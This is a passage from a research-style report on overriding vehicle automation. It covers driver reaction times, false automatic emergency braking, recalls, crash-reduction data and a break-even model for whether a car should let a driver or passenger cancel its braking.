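### When the passenger needs the car to leave

If a passenger's only control is a request to stop, it doesn't help when the car is already stationary and the danger is outside. In autumn 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number. She could not make the car leave. It would not drive at people, so anyone who knew this could keep it there by standing in the road. Waymo responded that riders can reach its support staff at any hour, and that the staff help them through the situation and work with the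 police.

No passenger should be able to order a car to run somebody over, and a frightened passenger may misread what the people outside want. But a human driver blocked by people has other choices, such as reversing or driving round them, and remote staff could make some of those choices for the passenger. Waymo's staff can suggest a path, which the car would still refuse if a person were in the way. Tesla's staff can lock the doors and nudge the car backwards.

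The staff first have to find out that something is wrong. A car normally requests help when its software is uncertain, so it may not request any if the software has correctly detected two pedestrians standing in front of it. Motional's remote staff can see outside the car but have no cameras or microphones in the cabin, so they would not hear a passenger shouting. The passenger has to call, wait for an answer and explain, possibly while somebody is trying the door handles. A few seconds' delay is harmless when the software cannot interpret traffic cones, but could matter a great deal here.

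A dedicated alarm button could shorten the time it takes to reach a remote worker. It could lock the doors, show the worker the outside cameras and let them choose a way out. The collision constraint would still prevent the car from driving into anyone, so a false alarm would do little harm.

The alarm would not help a passenger whose car is surrounded. Staff could call the police, who may be minutes away, or let the car creep forward and hope people step aside. At 2 mph most adults could get out of the way, but a worker relying on the car's cameras might not see someone who had fallen in front of the bumper and could not move away.

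## Whether people judge and act well in the seconds available

The four views disagree first about how well people can judge and act in a few seconds. People who want drivers to be able to override the car at any time must assume that most drivers will notice a fault, understand it and respond correctly before it causes a crash. People who would make overriding harder, or let the car refuse a command, doubt this. Remote staff have more time but can still be wrong, as in Austin.

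In experiments, how well drivers respond depends on what they have to do. Most people steer quickly when a car makes an obvious steering mistake. They are slower and much less reliable when the car brakes for no reason and they have to press the accelerator to override it.

### The steps in an override

An override takes five steps. The driver notices a problem, understands it, decides what to do and moves a hand or foot, and then the vehicle responds. Cameras can record when a driver moves but not when the driver understands, so researchers usually time the first three steps together.

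*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) timed these steps in a driving simulator in Ingolstadt, Germany. The 32 drivers, aged 24 to 46, used a Level 2 system on a country road and experienced two faults. In one, the car drifted over the centre line in a bend while another vehicle approached. In the other, the automatic emergency braking (AEB) misidentified a vehicle in a turning lane as an obstacle and braked while a lorry was following.

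| Step (average time) | Steering back into the lane | Pressing the accelerator to stop false braking |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, understand and decide | 0.37 s | 0.82 s |
| Move hands to the wheel, or foot to the pedal | 0.44 s | 1.09 s |
| Turn the wheel as far as needed | 0.65 s | Not applicable |
| Total | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |

The accelerator times come from only seven drivers. The other 25 never pressed the accelerator before the car stopped, so the averages understate how long people need. Five of the seven hesitated, and the slowest took 2.08 seconds to move a foot, switching back and forth between the pedals. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake, which drivers have practised for years, usually takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. Hardly any drivers have practised accelerating out of emergency braking.

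The car in the experiment braked at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car slows from 100 to about 66 km/h in 1.9 seconds.

The vehicle then takes more time to respond. If deceleration builds at 20 m/s³, it takes 0.4 seconds to reach 8 m/s². When the driver presses the accelerator during emergency braking, the software must register the press as an override and release the brakes before the car can speed up.

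Quick steering did not keep the cars in their lane either. All 31 drivers using the assistance in the bend crossed the centre line and spent an average of 1.9 seconds on the wrong side. The oncoming vehicle was 2.75 seconds away when they crossed, so a typical driver got back with less than a second to spare. The system's warning came too late to help, about 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the line.

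Takeover warnings in real cars can also come too late. In tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and another's came 0.47 seconds before. The Ingolstadt drivers typically needed at least 1.2 seconds to steer back.

### Taking over when the car asks

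Most research on this subject concerns takeovers, in which the car asks the driver to resume control or a hazard forces the driver to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

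Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something hands-free, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible warning, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

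The figures for closed eyes and audible warnings each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice suggests that drivers respond faster in experiments with repeated takeovers than they would on the road, where they may be taking over for the first time. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

The average is also weak evidence about pressing the accelerator, since Zhang and colleagues listed braking, steering and pressing a button as the ways of taking over.

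*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, also found that alerts make takeovers faster. However, it found that drivers took over faster in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that they took longer when they had to allow for other road users. Heavy traffic may make a situation feel more urgent but also give the driver more to check, so its net effect could depend on how each experiment set up the scene.

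Researchers have recently paid more attention to slow drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that takeover times are skewed. Some drivers need far longer than the average, so a time limit based on the average is too short for them. Many experiments allow seven seconds, which the review suggests may be too little for many drivers. Researchers recommend limits ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies behind those recommendations, drivers took about 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended limit left them another 6 seconds on average to deal with the situation.

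*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reached a similar figure in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each participant took control nine times at 100 km/h after being absorbed in a memory task. A margin of 5 to 6 seconds beyond the takeover time gave the best safety and comfort. The 2026 review also comes from Delft, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two came from separate groups.

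UNECE's Regulation 157 gives a Level 3 driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless something has failed severely. Adding a 6-second margin to the 2.72-second average response time gives 8.7 seconds, which is within that limit. But drivers who were holding a device averaged 3.61 seconds, for a total of 9.6 seconds, which leaves almost no extra time for those slower than average. People waking from sleep may need longer. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes an experiment that allowed them 30 seconds.

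Giving drivers more time to take control helps only if they start promptly. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* found that drivers had to begin within a few seconds to succeed, even when they had more time. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

A fast takeover can still go badly. In a 2017 simulator study of 75 drivers, Louw, Markkula and colleagues found that starting the avoiding manoeuvre late predicted a collision, but a long takeover time did not. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) concluded that knowing what is happening on the road does not by itself lead to a better manoeuvre, and that spare mental capacity matters more. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the best predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision.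 Drivers who were better at holding back automatic responses were more likely to crash, perhaps because they hesitated.

These results weaken the argument that drivers should have the final say because they can see the road. An emergency uses up the mental capacity they need to act on what they see. They also don't get the 10 seconds, because a Level 3 car brakes or swerves by itself when a collision is imminent, and a driver who disagrees has only until the manoeuvre ends to override it.

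### Interrupting a car that is already braking or swerving

A driver who receives a takeover request knows that they are supposed to take control. When the car brakes or swerves without such a request, the driver also has to decide whether to intervene.

Researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford studied this on a test track in a project funded by Safe-D, a US university research centre. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), 36 people with an average age of 54 sat at the wheel of a car that was presented as Level 3 but driven by an experimenter in the back seat. At about 45 mph (72 km/h), a vehicle ahead revealed a cardboard box in the road, and the test car either braked or steered around it at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²).

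Only two people intervened, one during braking and one during a swerve. Both pressed the brake and stopped safely, but neither had needed to intervene. Another nine reached for the wheel or brake but did not take over.

The two drivers pressed the brake 3.0 and 2.3 seconds after the manoeuvre began. The manoeuvre was gentle enough that they could still affect it, but a car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in 1.7 seconds, which is less time than either driver took. The participants also knew that an experimenter in the back had a second set of controls, which may have made them more willing to do nothing.

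Drivers intervene more often when the manoeuvre is more frightening. *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving* (Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring, 2022) reports two simulator experiments, with 100 participants in total, in which an automated car braked when another vehicle cut in at very close range. According to *Do you trust me?*, drivers took over between 15.7% and 25.5% of the time, and some of these interventions led to collisions. Drivers who trusted the automation less were more likely to take over. The summary does not give the share of interventions that ended in a collision or distinguish braking from accelerating.

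Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022) had 60 drivers in a simulator take over during a critical lane change. The drivers tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit an obstacle. The experiment required them to intervene, so it does not measure how often people would choose to. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, on critical braking, drivers braked too hard or changed lanes needlessly.

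In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024), 23 expert participants rode in a simulated Level 3 car that passed a parked vehicle on a city street while traffic approached. Everyone who overrode the car braked and took the wheel close to the oncoming traffic. Most participants had said they were confident in the system or felt generally safe, so a driver can trust a car overall and still distrust a particular manoeuvre.

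In all these experiments the car was supposed to be handling the situation correctly, so an intervention had little chance of helping. The false braking in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested the opposite case. The car was wrong, a lorry was behind it, and only the accelerator could cancel the braking. The 32 drivers responded as follows:

| Response before the car stopped | Drivers |
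|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move their foot | 9 |

When the car braked unnecessarily, only 22% of drivers used the override, and 22% pressed the brake, which could only prolong or worsen the stop. Half of the drivers had read instructions, based on real car manuals, that explained how to override the braking, but they did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that people cannot recall such instructions during so short and surprising an event.

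The researchers designed the test as a best case, with young drivers who had no other task and had already seen the lorry. Ordinary drivers may do worse, although some research has found that people take over faster in real traffic than in simulators.

This experiment is the most direct evidence on a "go" override, and it weakens the claim that the accelerator protects drivers from false braking, since the pedal helped about one driver in five. That is still a reason to keep it, because without it all 32 cars would have stopped in front of the lorry. The experiment did not test how many drivers would wrongly press the accelerator when the braking was justified.

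### Why drivers override emergency braking

The software would be easier to design if it could tell a deliberate override from a mistake. A student thesis at the University of Gothenburg, *Analyzing the override strategy for collision avoidance functions* (Varghaei and Dehghani, 2022), looked for patterns in how drivers behave when they override AEB. Varghaei and Dehghani used clustering, in which software groups similar unlabelled recordings. From these groups they developed a strategy that lets drivers override unwanted braking half a second sooner on average. They say the strategy still needs to be verified.

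Half a second is a useful gain, but the strategy might also accept a mistaken press sooner, because clustering groups drivers by their actions rather than their intentions. To find out, researchers would need cases where video or interviews show what the driver meant to do.

Bundeswehr University Munich's *Automatic Emergency Brake System* identifies another cause of unintended presses. Hard braking throws the car's occupants forwards, and if the driver's foot is resting on the accelerator, it pushes the pedal further down. The driver may not realise this, and the car would speed up as soon as the emergency braking ended.

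The university's researchers tested how drivers respond to both correct and false braking. In one test, participants drove past a roadside structure several times without incident before a cube-shaped object flew into their path and set off the brakes. The researchers recorded pedal use, steering and eye movements, partly to check whether drivers would jerk the wheel. Their account doesn't include how many people reacted in each way or how many interventions helped.

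In one design that came out of the trials, the accelerator does nothing during emergency braking. To get going again afterwards, the driver has to move from the accelerator to the brake and back. A foot that slides forward cannot complete that sequence, and neither can a panicking driver who keeps pressing one pedal. The design might therefore have stopped the Paris taxi from surging. Its disadvantage is that a driver cannot use the accelerator to override braking that was triggered by mistake.

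Data from real crashes may eventually help show how well drivers judge when to override. A UN rule in force since October 2022 requires new cars to record what their assistance systems did in the last five seconds before a collision, so investigators will be able to see whether a driver cancelled automatic emergency braking. But a driver who correctly cancels false braking usually has no crash to record, so these data alone would make overrides look more harmful than they are.

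### Crashes that test drivers prevented

Trained test drivers have a much better record than the drivers in the false-braking experiment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, almost all of them in 2019 with a test driver at the wheel. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what its software would have done over the next few seconds if the driver had not intervened and, where necessary, how nearby road users would have reacted.

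The cars were involved in 20 real contacts, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In the simulations, 27 more would have happened without the test drivers, so the drivers prevented 27 of 47 contacts, or 57%. Two of the real contacts would also have been more severe without the drivers. The paper counts those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight were simulated.

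In one case, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The software would have braked to a stop, and the other car would have hit it at 29 mph (47 km/h). In four others, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was preparing to turn right. The software would have turned into the passing car, but the test driver took over first.

Schwall and colleagues classify the events by type of collision and do not count how many test drivers braked, steered or accelerated. In the four right-turn cases, the test driver apparently made the car more cautious by holding it back from the turn. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a "go" override, in which the car slows for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross and the test driver resumes the original speed. The paper does not show how often such overrides were right.

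Less than 0.1% of the test drivers' takeovers prevented a contact that would have happened if the software had stayed in control. The drivers prevented 27 contacts, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. Even skilled people therefore intervene many times for each contact they prevent. This does not mean the drivers were wrong 99.9% of the time, because only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety.

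The results depend on Waymo's own models of how other drivers react, and they describe software from 2019. More recently, *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, reported 20 contacts and no injuries in Waymo's first million miles with nobody at the wheel, driven in parts of Arizona and California. Only two were serious enough to compare with a national database of police-reported crashes in which a vehicle was towed. These figures show how the software performs alone, but not how many of the contacts a person would have prevented.

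The Phoenix test drivers are good evidence that people can prevent crashes by taking over, at least when watching the car is their job. A trained test driver can take over as soon as another road user starts to behave oddly, before the software has to brake hard, while someone who has been reading a message needs several more seconds to respond.

### How good automation dulls attention

As automation improves, its supervisors get less practice at intervening. In Phoenix, test drivers prevented about one contact for every 226,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is about 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. For almost all of that time, a driver who stopped watching would have noticed no difference. The Tempe safety driver's habit of looking down at her phone had no consequences until the night of the fatal crash.

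Drivers can come to trust an automated system within minutes. The Ingolstadt drivers had travelled less than 9 km without a fault when their car drifted out of its lane, and 29 of the 31 had their hands off the wheel. The system allowed this for up to 15 seconds at a time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* also cites a long-term study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. That study found that drivers took their hands off the wheel more as they grew familiar with a system.

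Automation slows reactions too. In an earlier experiment that the Ingolstadt researchers cite, a strong crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Drivers using Level 2 assistance took 1.27 seconds to steer, compared with 0.69 seconds for those driving manually. In another, drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake when the assistance failed to respond to a vehicle braking ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 to 42 metres in that extra time.

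*Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), from the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, reports a study with Dresden University of Technology in which a secondary task made it harder for drivers to detect the system's errors. Drivers are allowed to do such tasks at Level 3, so they may miss the kind of fault that an override is supposed to correct.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. *Do you trust me?* cites two studies of Level 2 driving in which some people hit an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. The cameras that carmakers can use to detect drivers looking away cannot easily detect that an attentive-looking driver has stopped expecting to act.

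Inattention also makes some harmful overrides less likely, because a driver who is looking away may leave a correct manoeuvre alone. In the test-track experiment, 12 of the 34 people with usable video were looking away just before the car braked or swerved, and none of those 12 took over. The two people who intervened had both been looking ahead. However, an inattentive driver will also fail to override a manoeuvre that is wrong.

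## How often the automated constraint is wrong, and when an override pays

The four views also differ on how often the automation is wrong when it intervenes. A driver who cancels automatic emergency braking (AEB) is probably right if it mostly brakes for nothing, but probably mistaken, however sure they feel, if it rarely does so.

Researchers measure how often automatic braking is wrong by counting false activations per mile or by calculating the share of activations that are false. The share matters more for an override because it shows how likely the car is to be wrong once it has started braking. Even when false activations are very rare, they can make up most of a system's activations, because real emergencies are rare too.

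### False braking in field studies

For *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (2016), Grove, Atwood and colleagues put cameras and data recorders in 150 American lorries, which covered about 3.2 million miles. Automatic emergency braking engaged 264 times. The lorries had systems from two manufacturers, which the study calls A and B. One of A's 234 activations was false, compared with eight of B's 30. There were nine false activations in total, or about one per 360,000 miles. They were short and weak. B's lasted 0.29 seconds on average and braked at about 1.5 m/s², and A's did not slow the lorry at all.

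Grove and colleagues called an activation false only if the sensors were tracking something invalid or in another lane. In a further 68% of A's activations and 13% of B's, the object was real but the driver did not need to act to avoid a crash. If those count as wrong too, the error rate rises from 0.4% to 69% for A and from 27% to 40% for B, which makes A look much worse than B instead of much better.

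Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, report a much lower error rate for cars made by their employer, the Chinese company Li Auto. They first ran their software in shadow mode, recording when it would have braked without applying the brakes. Company experts reviewed every trigger from the first 10 million km and judged more than 100 correct for each false one, an error rate of under 1%. The software has since covered more than a billion km with braking switched on, but the ratio comes only from the shadow-mode driving.

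City buses did far worse. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a master's thesis written with Volvo Buses, Gong and Wang (2026) classed 63 of 123 activations (51%) on 20 buses as false. They counted an activation as false if the collision was still too far off, usually more than about 1.4 seconds away, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. The driver test is doubtful because a driver may see no need to brake when the bus is already braking. If the 21 activations that failed only that test are not counted as false, the share falls to 34%. But only 57 activations had enough data to calculate the time to collision, so 34% could be too low.

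Betschinske and Peters (2025) explain why such labels are difficult to assign. In a simulation, researchers can rerun the scene without the braking and see whether the vehicle crashes. On the road, the driver often reacts as well, and nobody knows exactly what would have happened without the braking.

*Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,021 Cadillacs for a year and 11.9 million miles. The cars braked automatically, or boosted the driver's own hard braking, about once per 10,000 miles. To find false activations without labelling each one, the researchers looked for places where activations recurred, since a bridge that triggers false braking in one car should do the same in others. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and car parks, but each involved only one car. This is a weak test because 1,021 cars spread over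 46 states would seldom use the same roads.

### Complaints, investigations and recalls

Regulators' records cover many more vehicles. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) published a Hyundai recall for front-camera software that can make AEB brake too early. Consumer Reports (2026) gives the number of reports and crashes. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler lorries, including the Freightliners mentioned earlier, and its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers the Volkswagen Atlas. NHTSA has also investigated about 295,000 Honda vehicles across two models for inadvertent braking (FOX 5 DC, 2025).

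| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports per 1,000 vehicles | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–26 | 421,078 | 376 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Daimler lorries, 2017–22 | About 250,000 | 347 | 1.4 | 24 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–22 | 295,125 | 475 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 1.9 | 1 |

One of the Daimler reports involved a death. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the lorry by 5 mph. The agency also found that lorries with a different supplier's AEB had a significantly lower claim rate than lorries of the same model and year with Daimler's own. Manufacturers A and B also differed widely in the earlier field study, so an average for "AEB" is a poor guide to a particular vehicle.

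Complaints cannot show what share of activations are false, because nobody knows what share of false activations drivers report. If the Hyundais each drove 10,000 miles and their AEB engaged as often as the Cadillacs' did, there would be about 438,000 activations. About 9% of those would be false if owners reported one false activation in 100, and 86% if they reported one in 1,000.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) examines Teslas slowing without cause while cruise control or Autopilot was on, a fault separate from AEB. The investigation covered 695,000 cars, and the agency counted 25,900 reports but no crashes. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph at motorway speed over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of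 2026. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing the low hazard, but did not rule out a defect.

The Tesla case supports keeping an override. Most of the Ingolstadt drivers failed to press the accelerator in time, but their car braked to a stop. The Teslas slowed for a few seconds, and their drivers could correct them. The override may be one reason nobody crashed.

### Crashes that automatic braking prevents

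The best American estimates of AEB's benefits come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

The study compared crashes in which a car ran into the one ahead with control crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) should not affect. If cars without AEB had 100 of these rear-end crashes for every 100 control crashes, and cars with AEB had 51, the reduction would be 49%. This method accounts for differences in how much people drive without needing their mileage. NHTSA's *PARTS* reports that a separate study using mileage found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% by the crash-based method.

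| Crash type | Reduction in cars with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Those with moderate or worse injuries | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Those with fatal or serious injuries | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |

The last row applies to cars whose AEB also detects pedestrians. Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so the figures measure the combined effect of the braking and the warning. They include all cars fitted with AEB, whether or not it was on. PARTS counted only crashes in which the equipped car hit another vehicle, so the reduction leaves out any crash in which false braking caused another vehicle to hit the equipped car from behind.

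That omission is probably small next to the benefit. The data include 115,223 rear-end crashes by cars with AEB. Without AEB there would have been roughly 226,000, so AEB prevented about 111,000. The four groups of vehicles in the complaints table had 32 reported crashes in total. The two datasets cover different vehicles and years, and drivers surely leave some crashes unreported, but underreporting is unlikely to account for a difference that large.

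These results are strong evidence for having AEB, but not for making it impossible to override. Drivers can generally cancel the braking in cars now on the road, so these reductions occurred with an override available. Removing the override could reduce crashes further only by preventing those that mistaken overrides now cause, such as the one in Paris.

### Needless stops by driverless vehicles

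A driverless car has nobody to press the accelerator and override the emergency brake when it engages by mistake. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows how such a brake can seem accurate in testing and still be wrong most of the times it engages on the road. The paper simulated a last-resort brake that works separately from the main driving software. When something crossed the vehicle's path, the brake engaged in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and in 799 of 71,497 harmless crossings (1.1%), so only 3% of its activations in the simulation were false.

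But the simulation had just two harmless crossings for each avoidable collision. If there were 1,000, and the brake performed as well on each kind as it did in the simulation, it would engage falsely 11 times for every 0.76 times it engaged correctly, so about 94% of its activations would be false. Designers therefore need an extremely low error rate on harmless scenes, and they usually get it by accepting that the system will miss some real dangers.

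*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports that adding an emergency brake to simulated self-driving software cut collisions from 77 to 28 in 300 runs. In some of the remaining collisions, the obstacle was outside the strip of road that the brake monitored until just before impact. With a wider strip, the brake would have detected most of those obstacles earlier, but widening the strip also caused false braking.

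Outsiders have little data on how often driverless cars wrongly refuse to move. A stationary car rarely causes a crash, so crash reports miss most of these cases. Requests to remote staff would be a better measure, but the companies that Senator Markey questioned would not disclose how often their staff intervene.

### A simple model of when an override pays

A simple model can show how accurate the automation must be before blocking the override is the better choice. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Let:

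- p be the chance that the constraint is wrong when it acts
- a be the chance that a person overrides a wrong constraint
- b be the chance that a person overrides a right one
- H be the harm of being held by a wrong constraint
- C be the harm of cancelling a right one.

Allowing the override pays if:

p × a × H > (1 − p) × b × C

The car should allow overrides when the good ones prevent more harm than the bad ones cause. Suppose people override the constraint 50% of the time when it is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right, and that a good override prevents 1 unit of harm while a bad one causes 10. If the constraint is wrong 20% of the time, good overrides prevent an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 units of harm and bad ones cause 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so the car should block the override. If it is wrong 80% of the time, the averages are 0.4 and 0.2, so the car should allow it.

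The two sides are equal when 0.5p = 1 − p, which gives p = 2/3. In general, the break-even point is:

p = bC / (aH + bC)

With these numbers, a car should block the override, even though its drivers are five times as likely to override a wrong constraint as a right one. At p = 0.2, 10% of activations lead to a good override and 8% to a bad one, so when a driver presses the accelerator, the chance that the car is wrong rises from 20% to 56%. The driver is more likely to be right than wrong, but a bad override does ten times as much harm as a good one prevents.

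The break-even point moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Situation | a | b | H | C | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 67% |
| Lorry close behind | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 17% |
| Few drivers override in time | 0.22 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 82% |
| Control that people rarely use by mistake | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 17% |

The 0.22 in the third row is the share of Ingolstadt drivers who pressed the accelerator during false braking. At Li Auto's error rate of under 1%, it is better to block the override in all four situations. At Manufacturer B's 27%, it is better to block it in the original example, but to allow it with a lorry close behind or with a better control, such as the F-16's paddle switch. The last row suggests that carmakers could gain as much from redesigning the override as from changing who has the final say.

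Whether an override is worthwhile can also depend on how "wrong" is defined. Manufacturer A's error rate is 0.4% if only phantom objects count, which is far below the original break-even point, but 69% if all unnecessary braking counts, which is just above it.

### What the model leaves out

The value of p varies widely between situations. Besides braking, the lorries that Grove and colleagues studied gave audible and visual warnings about stationary objects, and 97% to 98% of the warnings they sampled were false. Overhead objects and objects on bends often caused these false warnings. AEB may also be less effective on bends. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with AEB made up an unexpectedly large share of rear-end crashes on curved roads, on wintry surfaces and among older drivers, though it did not measure effectiveness directly. A car could use its map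 to make an override easier under a bridge than on an open road.

The model also treats a and b as fixed, but both can change as drivers learn from experience. Drivers who experience frequent false braking may start to override by habit, even when the braking is justified. Drivers who almost never experience AEB learn nothing about it, so a more accurate system gives them less practice at recognising its mistakes. In the study by Flannagan and colleagues, 44% of the cars never triggered the system in a year, and the researchers thought drivers were unlikely to adapt to something so rare.

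Finally, the model applies only if drivers leave the system on. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, warns that drivers will switch off a system that regularly makes mistakes. If blocking the override led one driver in ten to switch AEB off, a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes would shrink to 44%. Blocking overrides would have to prevent at least enough crashes to make up that difference.

### Which systems drivers switch off

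Drivers mostly leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) on. *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) describes a 2016 inspection of cars brought in for service at 14 dealerships around Washington, D.C. AEB was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane departure prevention, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, was on in only 8%. The Cadillac drivers kept full automatic braking on for 96% of their driving time.

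Default settings probably explain part of this. Tesla's AEB turns back on every time the car starts, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023). Few people will open a menu before each trip to avoid something that may happen once a year.

The inspections did not record why drivers had switched lane systems off, so they cannot show that false alarms were the cause. The lorry study suggests another explanation. Its lane departure warnings sounded between 2.4 and 14.5 times an hour, depending on the manufacturer, whereas AEB engaged less than once in 11 hours. Only 1% to 2% of the lane warnings were false. Most came when drivers crossed a line on purpose without signalling, so they were technically correct but alerted drivers to something they already knew.

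If car drivers feel the same way, making lane systems more accurate will not persuade many of them to leave the systems on. They will also be less likely to turn off a system for refusing an override if it rarely acts, like automatic emergency braking (AEB), than if it corrects them several times an hour.

### Better sensors and rare faults

AEB is improving. *Safety Progress in New AEB Technology* (2024), by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 2024 models avoided every forward collision in its tests at up to 35 mph (56 km/h), while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. On the road, PARTS found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% for 2021 to 2023.

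AEB can miss fewer dangers without braking falsely more often. *Vision Zero* (2019) says designers usually accept more missed dangers to keep false activations extremely rare. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was an extreme case of this trade-off. In simulation, however, a learning method from Wang and colleagues did better than Li Auto's older rules on both counts. The score for reducing collision severity rose from 47.5 to 67.8 out of 100, and the score for avoiding needless braking rose from 96.2 to 97.7. Some of the other learning methods they tried also improved the collision score but braked needlessly much more often.

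The case for refusing an override gets stronger as p falls. If p is 1% in the original example, good overrides prevent 0.005 units of harm and bad ones cause 0.99, almost 200 times as much. *Vision Zero* proposes braking earlier and limiting jerk, which also strengthens this case because false activations do less harm and drivers have less need to cancel them.

However, even when the average error rate is low, AEB in a few cars can be wrong most of the time. Hyundai estimates that about 1% of the recalled vehicles, or roughly 4,200, have the defect, according to The Brake Report. If AEB in one of those cars is wrong nine times out of ten, the two sides of the model are 0.45 and 0.1, and its driver should be able to override it even if no other driver should.

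Such a driver may wait a long time for a repair. Many Atlas owners told NHTSA that Volkswagen dealers could not reproduce the false braking or said it was normal. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026), two years after General Motors began notifying owners of a recall for unexpected emergency braking, it had repaired 51,920 of 55,755 vehicles, leaving about 3,800 unrepaired.

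A car could use its history to decide when to allow an override. Suppose 1% of cars are faulty and 90% of their activations are false, while only 1% of the other cars' activations are false. If a car's first activation is false, the chance that it is faulty rises from 1% to 48%, and the chance that its next activation will be false is about 43%. If the second is false too, those chances rise to 99% and 89%. With the original break-even point of 67%, the car should refuse an override until it has braked falsely twice and allow one from then on.

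The car would need to recognise its own false activations, which Betschinske and Peters found difficult even for researchers. But it has more evidence after an activation than it did at the time. An obstacle that vanished as the car approached was probably never there, and the driver could confirm this once the car was safely parked.

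## Who may override, and who answers for it

In an ordinary car, the driver controls the vehicle and is responsible for how it moves. Automation can separate control from responsibility. A driver may be legally responsible for a car that does not respond to the accelerator, or may cancel the braking of a car whose manufacturer is responsible for the driving.

Each of the four views implies a different division of authority and responsibility. If drivers can always override the car, it seems fair to hold them responsible, as long as they had time to act. If the car can refuse a command, its manufacturer should answer for wrong refusals. With a graded override, the split of authority between driver and car changes from moment to moment, so a court can't assign responsibility without a record of who did what. Remote staff act for an employer, who can be held responsible for their mistakes.

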